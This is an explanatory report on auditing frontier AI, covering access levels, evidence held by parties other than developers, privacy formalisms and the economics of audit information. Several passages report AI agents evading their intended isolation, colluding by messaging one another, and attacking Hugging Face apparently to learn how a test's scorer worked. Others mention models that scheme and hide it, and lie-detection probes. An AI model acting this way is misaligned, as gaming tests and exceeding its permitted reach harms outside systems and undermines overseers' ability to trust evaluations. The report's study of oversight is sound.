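# Auditing advanced AI with information its developers do not hold

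## What an AI audit needs to know and who holds the information

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation that built it, against a stated question or standard. An auditor might ask whether a hiring tool passes over qualified women, or whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. AI audits can follow the pattern of older industries, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of American cars. A federal agency checks vehicles against safety and emissions rules, and the Environmental Protection Agency audits the fuel-economy figures that manufacturers disclose. The company that trained the model holds much of the evidence an AI audit needs. Weapons laboratories, hospitals, courts, researchers and the people whom a system affects hold some too, and they often have reasons not to share it.

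A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model. A deployer, such as a hospital, bank or court, uses a model in its own product or decisions. One company can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains models and offers them to the public through ChatGPT. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also use "developer" for firms that significantly add to an existing model's capabilities, for instance by training it further. Their proposal concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and excludes companies that only deploy. They reason that developers control the basic nature of a system's capabilities and behaviour, so an improvement there carries through to many products. They accept that high-risk settings will also need their own assessments.

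An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example through a set of hacking exercises with an automatic scorer. An audit is broader and usually draws on evaluations, records and outcomes. Who appoints the auditor also matters. Cen and Alur distinguish three types: an internal auditor works for the organisation being audited, an external auditor is independent but under contract to it, and a third-party auditor, which may be a regulator, a journalist or a charity, has no contract with it. Writers on frontier AI often do not clearly distinguish external from third-party auditors. For example, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) counts any assessment by an organisation distinct from the developer as a third-party evaluation, whoever arranged it.

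### Levels of access to a model

Discussions of what an auditor may see usually start from three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can query the model and read its outputs but cannot see its internal workings. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the ability to train the model further.

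The boundaries between levels of access are less firm than their names suggest. Many current models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say black-box access can include seeing this reasoning, whereas Brundage and colleagues treat it as a mark of grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues also distinguish access to the model from information about it, such as its training data, and from time to evaluate it, both of which an evaluator may lack. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

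### The argument over what developers must reveal

Most of the debate about AI audits concerns how to get information from developers. Hurel and colleagues, whose Google-supported project drew on 39 experts, describe a stand-off in which developers restrict access because of security concerns while evaluators lack the information they need. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz adds that nobody outside those laboratories could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

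One of those incidents led to an outside investigation whose terms are unusually well documented. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what its investigators could and could not do.

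Three researchers took part: two from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, on contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was for two, but OpenAI twice invited them back after they had raised questions about the data and noted gaps in it. The agreement of 29 July confined them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
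2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What was the sequence of their key actions?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did different instances of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym exercise contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last of these. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went and whether the planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had earlier acknowledged that an investigation that included root causes could take weeks or months.

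METR could publicly describe the high-level scope and terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI also limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The researchers could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly or query the main model in the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They could request datasets, and they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a dump of the agents' messages. METR took no payment but used OpenAI's models for the analysis for free, which was worth roughly $400,000.

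The exercise still had value under these terms. METR found OpenAI's staff forthcoming and stated that, apart from what the report noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. But METR's researchers also admitted they worried that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this worry had affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. More access would not remove this worry for an auditor who depends on being invited.

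The latest proposals would give auditors more access. In an "embedded assessment", independent evaluators work inside the company and have access similar to an employee's to systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts METR's work at OpenAI as the second such assessment, after a three-week pilot at Anthropic by a single METR researcher. It reports that the chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting more. Legislators are also making proposals. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal legislation in the United States, as well as executive actions and industry plans.

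Brundage and colleagues have compiled perhaps the fullest list of what an auditor might ask for. It has more than thirty entries, from model weights and computing records to board minutes and casual conversations with staff. The company itself can provide or arrange nearly all the non-public entries. Even user complaints and letters from regulators are listed as correspondence with the company. The clearest exception is an entry on asking external parties to confirm that they were involved and to what extent.

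Even critics of the emphasis on access focus on the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) argue that the dispute over access has obscured the question of how much data and computing power an auditor needs. In one experiment, they trained 1,650 small classifiers and measured how accurately an auditor could estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More data and computing power improved the estimates more than deeper access did. Access was decisive in a second task, detecting a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. But by "data" they mean the number of queries the auditor can make to the model. The queries in the first experiment were synthetic and came with group labels, so the auditor did not have to find out who belonged to which group.

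### Information that the developer does not have

The Hugging Face case includes a small example of evidence from outside the developer. OpenAI ended the investigation period on 13 July, saying the last meaningful attack took place that day. Hugging Face publicly reported cutting the agents' access on the same date, and METR found that the transcripts agreed. But Hugging Face holds the server records that bear on what the agents reached once inside, and OpenAI has only its agents' side of the exchange.

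Outside-held information is non-public information of this sort, which an audit needs and the developer does not have. It falls into roughly five kinds.

| Kind of information | Who typically holds it | What stops them sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technical knowledge | Weapons laboratories, intelligence and biodefence agencies | Secrecy law; the danger of spreading the knowledge |
| Reserved tests | Researchers, universities, testing organisations, government institutes | Risk of contamination; commercial value; wish to publish first |
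| Group attributes | The people concerned, employers, health services, statistical agencies | Privacy law; distrust of how others will use the data |
| Outcomes after the model was used | Courts, hospitals, lenders, public registries | Privacy law; fear of liability |
| Deployers' records and working environments | Banks, hospitals, public agencies, software firms | Commercial value; security; duties to customers and patients |

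Nuclear weapon design is the clearest case of dangerous technical knowledge. American law treats such information as secret from the moment it is created, no matter who creates it. A weapons designer at a national laboratory could read a model's answer about an explosive lens and judge whether the device would work, but could not lawfully tell a developer's staff who lack clearance which step was right. Brundage and colleagues note that AI companies, too, already withhold details of how they think someone might misuse a model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because those details could help an attacker.

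A reserved test is a set of questions kept secret so that no model trains on them. Suppose a mathematician has solved a hard problem but not yet published the solution. The problem is a good test of a model only while it stays out of the training data. Once questions or answers get in, the model's score rises without any gain in ability. This is called contamination. Sending the problem to a developer's servers creates that risk even if nobody intends it, and the mathematician may also lose the chance to publish first. Testers may also need to guard their material from the models they are testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and METR concluded that they went there mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

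Group attributes are the personal characteristics, such as race, sex or disability, by which a bias audit compares results. New York City requires automated hiring tools to have an annual bias audit, in which an independent auditor compares outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity. The firm that built the tool may have seen only applicants' CVs. If anyone recorded an applicant's race, it was probably the employer, on a separate form. Where no record exists, the auditor can estimate the attribute from other data, which is called proxy inference. The UK government's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* gives the example of guessing gender from a forename, and warns that accuracy depends heavily on the context and the name. Removing personal details before sharing data eases the legal difficulty, but according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data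 Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, anonymisation can mask disparities, and incomplete data tend to make them look smaller than they are.

Some facts an audit needs do not exist until after the developer has finished testing. For example, a court may consult a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. Months later, the court's files show whether the defendant came back for trial, but the company that made the score may never find out. *Response to OSTP on National AI Priorities*, submitted to the White House science office by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, compares this stage with the monitoring of medicines after they reach the market. It proposes that third parties securely supply auditors with data on a system's effects. Privacy law is one obstacle to this, and another is that a careful record of harm can be used as evidence against whoever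 kept it.

Deployers also hold information about the setting in which a model is used. Hurel and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which combines the model with an interface, data sources and safety filters for a particular use. The same model can be part of many systems with different risks. A bank that licenses a model to answer customers will add its own instructions and connect its own account records, and its staff will correct some of the answers. A faithful copy of that system would expose customers' finances and the bank's security measures. It can be hard to tell which of this information the developer lacks. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may process every question and reply, as far as its contract with the bank allows, and still not know what an employee did with the reply.

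Many of these holders are non-market actors, which do not act mainly for sale or profit, such as government agencies, universities, charities and public data trustees. Banks and commercial testing firms are market actors. Whoever the holder is, the developer usually has secrets to protect too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) formalises the need to protect both sides' secrets as a mutual privacy problem. One technical response is the secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues apply secure enclaves to AI testing in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*.

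Another response is to use a data intermediary, an organisation that stands between those who hold data and those who want to use it, and controls the terms of use. It might keep job applicants' ethnicity on file, run the auditor's comparison itself and release only the totals. When the UK government looked for intermediaries offering this type of service for demographic data, it knew of none operating in the country. It suggested that few organisations wanted to go first while demand was unclear and the data were risky to handle.

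## The argument that access to the developer is not enough

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, published in 2023, argues that AI companies often do not know what happens to people after they use a product. In its example, a film streaming service recommends a film late in the evening, and a subscriber watches it and then sleeps badly. The service has a record of the recommendation and of how long the subscriber watched, but not of how they slept. In its later submission to the White House science office, OpenMined adds that the evidence may exist in a sleep-tracking app, but that privacy and competitive concerns make it hard to share.

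An auditor could have complete access to the streaming service, including the recommendation model's weights and every viewing log, and still not know how anyone slept. The general argument runs as follows:

1. To answer an audit question, an auditor needs a certain set of facts, R.
2. The developer holds a set of facts, I.
3. Full access to the developer gives the auditor everything in I, plus whatever the auditor can work out by combining I with public knowledge.
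4. If part of R lies outside I, and the auditor cannot work it out in this way, full access to the developer leaves the question unanswered.
5. For some important audit questions, part of R does lie outside I in this way.
6. For those questions the auditor needs another source, however much the developer reveals.

The first four steps are close to true by definition. But different evidence can sometimes answer the same question, so the argument holds only if every adequate set of facts includes something the developer lacks. The main dispute is over step 5, which is a claim about who knows what. This claim is plainly false for some questions. For example, whether a model can write working malware is a question about the model, and the developer may hold everything needed to answer it.

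Evidence for step 5 comes from work on systems in use. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, divide what an evaluator needs into upstream information, about how the developer built the model, and downstream information, about its deployment and use. Downstream information includes incident and complaint records, evidence of how staff supervise the system, and what happens to the people it affects. If anyone holds this information, it is the organisations that deploy and use the system. Kalkar and colleagues say that often nobody collects it, even when the developer deploys its own system.

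*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) partly counts against this argument. It notes that detailed logs and the circumstances of failures are often available only to the organisation that develops or operates a system. When one company does both, as with a public chatbot, it holds a great deal of information about use, but that information probably doesn't cover what happens after the conversation ends.

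A data-sharing agreement can give an auditor information that someone is withholding, but it does not help when nobody has collected the information. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that data on the effects of AI systems mostly do not exist, because developers have no incentive to collect them and deployers often lack the technical capacity. If no subscriber wears a sleep tracker, for example, the auditor has to run a study to get the data.

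Access to a deployer can also be insufficient. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to retrieve data from its own algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely records.

### A worked example with error rates

Suppose a system has 10,000 users. A majority group makes up 90% of them, and the system makes an error for 10% of its members. A minority group makes up the other 10%, and the system makes an error for 30% of its members. The overall error rate is:

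0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 9% + 3% = 12%

That amounts to 900 errors in the majority and 300 in the minority. A developer that has not recorded who belongs to which group sees 1,200 errors among 10,000 users. It would see the same total if both groups had an error rate of 12%.

If a is the majority's error rate and b the minority's, the developer knows only that 0.9a + 0.1b = 0.12. This is one equation with two unknowns, so the minority's rate could be anywhere from zero, with the majority's at 13.3%, to 100%, with the majority's at 2.2%. Collecting more unlabelled results would measure the overall 12% error rate more precisely but would not show how the errors divide between the two groups.

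According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data because they never collected it, people declined to give it, or the records are inconsistent. In some settings this data is missing more often for one group than for another, so the users who have it on record may not be representative.

A second dataset does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) consider an auditor with two datasets. One records the system's decisions along with details such as surname and postcode. The other, such as a census, links those details to race but contains no decisions. They prove that the two datasets together generally do not determine common measures of disparity, because a range of values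 fits both.

### Adding a third party to the mutual privacy problem

Even when a fact exists, its holder may want to keep it secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne give a formal account of this in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Their account has two actors, a model owner M and an external evaluator E. For each actor i, with j as the other actor, they define three sets:

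- I_i is the information that i knows.
- P_i ⊂ I_i is i's private set, the part of its information that it wants to keep from j.
- R_i ⊂ I_j is i's required set, the information that i may demand from j for the evaluation.

"Information" here includes access to models and datasets as well as assurances, such as confirmation that a secret has stayed secret. A privacy problem exists if either P_M ∩ R_E or P_E ∩ R_M is non-empty, and a mutual privacy problem exists if both are non-empty.

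Their verbal explanation of the first condition, P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅, reverses the symbols. They describe it as the case in which the model owner wants to know something that the evaluator wants to keep private, which would be P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅. P_M contains the model owner's secrets and R_E contains what the evaluator requires, so the first condition describes an evaluator who needs something the model owner wants to hide, such as the training data. The error doesn't affect the definition, because they add "or vice-versa" and a mutual problem requires both conditions anyway.

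Conflicts in the direction P_E ∩ R_M are often indirect. A developer may not need to read an evaluator's test questions, but it wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits. Monitoring the evaluator's activity would provide that assurance but would also expose the questions.

The more serious limitation is the condition R_E ⊂ I_M, which means that the developer holds everything the evaluator needs. The sleep example cannot meet this condition. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary, but it would watch the evaluation and pass on what each side is entitled to know, without contributing any facts of its own.

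The model can be extended with a third holder, H, such as the company behind the sleep-tracking app. The evaluator must then be able to work out R_E from I_M and I_H together, so R_E no longer has to lie inside I_M. Secrets also need a second label for the actor they are kept from, because a hospital might show its records to an auditor but not to a developer. P_ij is the information that i wants to keep from j, and a privacy problem exists between i and j whenever P_ij ∩ R_j is not empty. The number of possible privacy problems rises from two with two actors to six with three.

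If the auditor finds that late-night recommendations harm sleep, the streaming service may reasonably ask to check the sleep data behind the finding, but the app company may not want another technology firm to see the data. The two-party model does not include this conflict, P_HM ∩ R_M. To handle such conflicts, Kalkar and colleagues propose that when an evaluation draws on both a developer's and a deployer's information, each should receive the findings relevant to its own system without the other's confidential material.

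The streaming service knows who watched which film, and the app company knows who slept badly, but neither can tell alone whether these were the same people. To find out, someone has to match the records person by person, and secure enclaves are one proposed way to do so without exposing them. Even matched records would not settle whether the recommendations affect sleep, since people who already sleep badly may watch more films at night. The most direct test would be to vary the recommendations at random and compare how people slept. Only the streaming service could vary them, so the auditor would still need the developer's cooperation.

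### Whether developers can hire experts or collect the data

One objection is that a developer can acquire information it lacks, for example by hiring a virologist, paying subscribers to wear sleep trackers or asking users for their ethnicity. The developer also usually knows its own model best. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of an evaluation by ARC, the group now called METR. After reading the final report, Anthropic realised that it could have helped the evaluators find concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach.

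The objection holds for expertise that people can lawfully sell and for data that users are willing to share. The developer can obtain these itself, so if it lacks them, it has chosen not to spend the money.

Access to the developer is not enough where the law prevents the developer from obtaining the information an audit needs. A weapons designer who joins an AI company remains subject to secrecy law. Kallus and colleagues note that American lenders may not collect applicants' race or ethnicity for credit cards, car loans or student loans, although they may for mortgages. Health insurers and hospitals also lack these data for most of their members and patients, partly because collection is expensive and partly because people fear discrimination.

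Other information loses its value to an audit once the developer has it. Bucknall and colleagues discuss the example of the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Some of the company's cars contained software that recognised the official American test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The software made the emission controls underperform when it did not detect the test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that Volkswagen could not have done this so precisely without detailed knowledge of the test. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when someone is testing its model. An audit that relies on a reserved test therefore works only if part of R stays outside I.

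Even when the developer does collect the data, the auditor must trust the developer's choice of what to measure and whom to ask. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* observes that the evaluator with the best access to evidence may not be the most independent of the result.

### Whether deeper access to the model can substitute

Another objection, which is sometimes right, is that an auditor with more access to a model needs less from anyone else. For example, GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in documents. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this is less impressive if the training data contained many such drawings. An auditor who could search the training data could check for them without a third party's help.

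Goyal and colleagues made the most systematic measurements of what access can replace. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's access to the audited model's internals, the number of queries (their measure of data) and the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the probe (their measure of computing power). They ran each combination 64 times.

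The fairness task was to estimate the gap between two groups. It used the 1,650 small classifiers, which Goyal and colleagues had deliberately given gaps of different sizes. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries at a time.

The second task, detecting substituted responses, used 1,500 small classifiers. The researchers chose substitute inputs that would change the model's answer but be hard to spot.

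The third task was to detect lies by four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The models had been asked whether various statements were true, sometimes with instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right.

For the fairness task, the table shows the reduction in the average error of the estimated gap. For the other two tasks, it shows a detection score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Hidden layers are the intermediate stages of a model's calculation.

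| Task | More access | More data (queries) | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error fell by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Substituted responses | Score rose by 0.08 with the model's raw numerical output, then 0.06 with the layer nearest the output and 0.05 with the layer nearest the input | Gains up to about 100 queries per model | Little gain beyond the smallest probes |
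| Lies | Score rose by 0.13 with the hidden layer nearest the output, then by 0.01 or less per layer | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 from a probe 25 times larger |

Access added little in the fairness task because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. Access was necessary for substituted responses. With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries.

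Lie detection fell in between. On average, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave a score of 0.90, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92, and 3,000 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.98. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, and for Mistral more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes did no better than guessing on Llama's and Mistral's lies. Extra access or data sometimes made detection worse, possibly because the probe had fitted its training examples too closely.

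These results bear on the argument only indirectly, because the experiments never tested what happens when information held outside the developer is missing. The fairness task supplied the group labels and did not depend on what later happened to anyone. In the lie-detection task, the researchers already knew which statements were true. Goyal and colleagues say that their method requires the correct answers to train and score the probes. The experiments measured how well an auditor can use what a developer provides when the auditor already has the rest of R. The failure on new kinds of lie still offers some support for the argument, because full access did not make up for a lack of labelled examples.

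Deeper access can substitute for outside information when the question is about the model itself, such as whether it is lying or has memorised a test. It can also help when an auditor can indicate a person's group in the input, for instance by submitting the same CV under a man's name and a woman's. This test shows how the model responds to names, but not how real applicants fared, which also depends on who applied and what the employer did with the scores.

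Galdon Clavell and Magaard go further and argue that evaluation mostly requires examining outcomes rather than having access to model weights. Their experience is largely with deployed systems, such as one that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, where an auditor can observe what happened to many people. The claim does not apply to a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because evaluators need to assess that risk before any harm occurs. Lack of access is a serious obstacle to doing so. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators had rarely, if ever, received training data, model internals or even basic documentation about training and deployment.

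### Whether a capable model already knows what the outsider knows

A third objection grows stronger as models improve. Developers train their models on much of the published scientific record, and a capable model may be able to work out things that nobody has published, such as the mathematician's proof or an engineering detail that a laboratory keeps secret. Part of R would then be inside I after all, in the model's weights.

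The objection holds where the auditor can check the answer without the outsider. If a model writes a proof that software can verify, the auditor does not need a mathematician to confirm it. If a program is supposed to sort a list or break a cipher, the auditor can run it to see whether it works.

In other fields, access to a model does not give auditors the expertise to check its answers. For example, an audit might test whether a model can correctly explain how to make a particular weapon work. An auditor without weapons expertise cannot tell a correct design from a plausible mistake, and asking the same model to grade its own answer would be circular. A second model could judge the answer, but someone would first have to test that model against answers already known to be right. A qualified checker is needed more urgently if the first model can produce a correct design.

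Facts about particular people are even harder to recover. A model cannot work out from general knowledge how a subscriber slept last Tuesday or whether a defendant came back for trial. Group membership is an intermediate case, because a model can often guess it from other details, but Kallus and colleagues proved a limit on what such guesses can achieve.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example knows which of two districts each of its 10,000 users lives in. A census shows that 900 of the 1,000 users in the north belong to the minority, but only 100 of the 9,000 in the south. The developer counts 280 errors in the north and 920 in the south. The north has only 100 majority users, so between 180 and 280 of its errors affected the minority. In the south, between 0 and 100 did. The minority therefore had between 180 and 380 errors in total, an error rate of 18% to 38%. The majority's rate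 is between 9.1% and 11.3%. The auditor can now be sure that the system serves the minority worse, but not by how much.

That conclusion depends on how strongly the groups are separated. Suppose instead that each district had 5,000 users, with 100 minority users in one and 900 in the other. With the same true error rates of 10% and 30%, the minority's possible rate would run from 0% to 78%, and the auditor could not tell which group had the higher error rate. A more capable model cannot narrow this range from the same counts, because every value in the range fits those counts equally well. It might narrow the range by finding a better clue to group membership, perhaps in how users write. To find the exact rates, the auditor would need to know each user's group.

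## Why markets may undersupply the information, and what audit laws require

An auditor who needs facts that the developer lacks could try to buy them. Auditors already pay for surveys and expert advice, and a hospital or a mathematician might also be willing to sell information. Economic theory gives several reasons to expect that auditors would still buy less information than audits need, though some kinds are easier to buy than others.

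### Selling a secret

Buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Kenneth Arrow described this problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), and economists call it Arrow's disclosure paradox.

Suppose a microbiologist offers a developer a set of questions that show whether a model gives real help to someone making a pathogen. A good set is worth $1 million to the developer and a bad set is worth nothing. The developer thinks one offer in five is good, so it will pay at most $200,000 for questions it has not seen. If a good set costs $400,000 to write, the microbiologist will not write it, even though it would be worth far more than that to the developer. Showing the developer the questions would prove their quality, but the developer could then copy them or train the model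 on them, which would spoil the test.

Partial solutions exist. A confidentiality agreement helps if the seller can prove a breach, which is hard when the alleged breach is a few hundred questions in a vast body of training data. A firm that sells to the same customers every year has a reputation to protect, so buyers can trust it more. A seller can also run the test itself and sell only the result. These solutions suit established testing firms better than a mathematician with one unpublished proof.

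### Who benefits from a safety finding

A published safety finding is a public good because one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others, and people who didn't pay for it can use it too. For example, a study of whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice to heart patients might cost $500,000 and be worth $50,000 to each of 40 hospitals. The study would be worth $2 million to the hospitals together, but none would pay for it alone, and each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

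A buyer can avoid this by keeping the finding private, but then the other hospitals learn nothing. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) warn that the private parties who learn most from inside access may not want to share what they learn. The paper cites oil companies' research on climate change and the financial auditors who withheld information in the Enron scandal.

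Developers pay for some findings because faults that annoy customers cost them money. But Apollo Research doubts that they will also pay to find the faults that most need outside scrutiny. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Apollo wants third parties to examine how models behave during training, in case a model learns to scheme (pursue its own aims covertly) and then to hide it. Apollo is sceptical of selling this work to developers as help with debugging. A developer's own engineers are best placed to fix the faults it already looks for, and the developer has the least reason to look for other faults.

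Many of the people a harmful model could hurt are not the developer's customers. Stein and colleagues treat this as a reason for government intervention, since developers may severely harm people who never agreed to bear that harm. Those people would benefit from an audit, but they are not the ones buying it.

### Data that reveal facts about other people

One person's data can also reveal facts about others, so the price that person accepts for it does not reflect everyone's loss of privacy (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar, *Too Much Data*, 2022).

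Suppose two sisters would each pay $10 to keep a hereditary condition private, and either sister's genetic record reveals 80% of what a buyer wants to know about the other. If one sells her record, the other loses $8 worth of privacy and may as well sell her own for a little over $2. If each expects the other to sell, a buyer can get both records for about $4, although the sisters together lose $20 worth of privacy.

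*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2022) models an intermediary that buys data from consumers and resells it to a firm. The intermediary can pay each consumer less because other people's data already predict much of that consumer's behaviour. It hides consumers' identities if and only if doing so increases the total gain to everyone involved.

On their own, these theories predict too much data sharing. They support a claim of undersupply only because sharing data for an audit can have the opposite side effect, a benefit to other people. When a job applicant discloses a disability, an auditor can estimate more accurately how a hiring tool treats all disabled applicants. The applicant bears the whole risk that an employer will misuse the disclosure, while the benefit is spread across the group. A market could therefore supply plenty of shopping histories but few reliable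 records of disability.

### Information that nobody may sell

Some holders could not legally sell their information. American secrecy law covers nuclear weapon designs, and the Census Bureau may not release individual answers. Federal health privacy rules generally forbid hospitals from selling identifiable patient records without the patients' permission, with exceptions such as fees that cover the cost of preparing data for research.

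Legislators barred these sales because they judged that free trade in bomb designs or medical records would do more harm than good, so the bars are not market failures in the usual sense. That AI audits need such information does not show that the legislators were wrong. An audit that needs it has to find a lawful way to use it without buying it.

### When the audited company pays

Audits are also sold, usually to the company being audited. An auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and little reason to spend its fee looking for court or hospital records that might embarrass the client.

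Stein and colleagues cite an experiment on this problem by Esther Duflo and colleagues, published in 2013. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

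### What markets can supply

Markets already supply a good deal of expertise. Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit doctors, lawyers and scientists to write tasks for AI models and grade the answers. This largely avoids Arrow's paradox, because the client is buying the experts' time rather than a secret. It can judge the value of that time from their qualifications and past work.

Commercial evaluators can also spread the cost of a test over many clients. Apollo similarly argues that the ability to detect scheming does little to distinguish one developer's product from another's, so one outside evaluator could develop this skill and use it at several companies. But investors may hold back while demand for evaluations depends on developers' goodwill. The European think tank interface argued that requiring third-party assessment by default would give new evaluators the certainty they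 need to enter the market.

Insurers have a more direct interest in what happens after deployment, because they pay when things go wrong. American fire insurers helped to finance Underwriters Laboratories, the forerunner of the testing company UL Solutions, in the 1890s. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from UL Solutions and from the AI Underwriting Company, a newer firm that insures AI agents. An insurer's claims files record outcomes that a developer may have no record of. But they cover only insured losses that somebody noticed and claimed for, and the insurer has a commercial reason to keep them from its competitors.

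Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a market for AI regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would set the outcomes that AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to make sure they do. Each company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed to secure the required outcomes.

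The proposal would create demand where there was none. Because companies would choose their own regulators, it could also reward lenient ones unless the government could tell whether regulators were achieving the required outcomes. The government would need evidence of this from hospitals, courts or others who had seen the results, so it would face the same problem of obtaining outside-held information when overseeing the regulators.

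Of the five kinds of outside-held information, markets seem best at supplying reserved tests, at least where experts can write new ones for a fee. They can also supply group attributes from paid volunteers, although people who refuse may differ from those who accept. A bank that wants assurance about its chatbot has a reason to give an auditor its records. Markets are much worse at supplying classified knowledge, court and hospital outcomes for identifiable people, and a researcher's single unpublished result.

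### Public and private auditors in other industries

Stein and colleagues studied who carries out audits in nine high-risk settings, eight in the United States and one in the European Union (large online platforms). They divided an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

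Public bodies tended to do more where an audit was what Stein and colleagues call "critical". Four conditions make it so:

- The harm to outsiders could be severe.
- The risks are poorly understood.
- Checking the company's claims is expensive.
- The audit involves sensitive information.

Public bodies also did more in markets with a few large firms, where there are fewer audits to carry out.

To compare the industries, they scored each from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on these conditions and on market concentration, public attention and the rarity of the necessary skills. The table gives the averages for the seven settings for which they also estimated the size of the public auditing staff. The last column scales that staff to an industry with annual revenue of $25 billion, their figure for American generative AI in 2024.

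| Setting | Average score | Public auditing staff | Staff scaled to $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 1.50 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |

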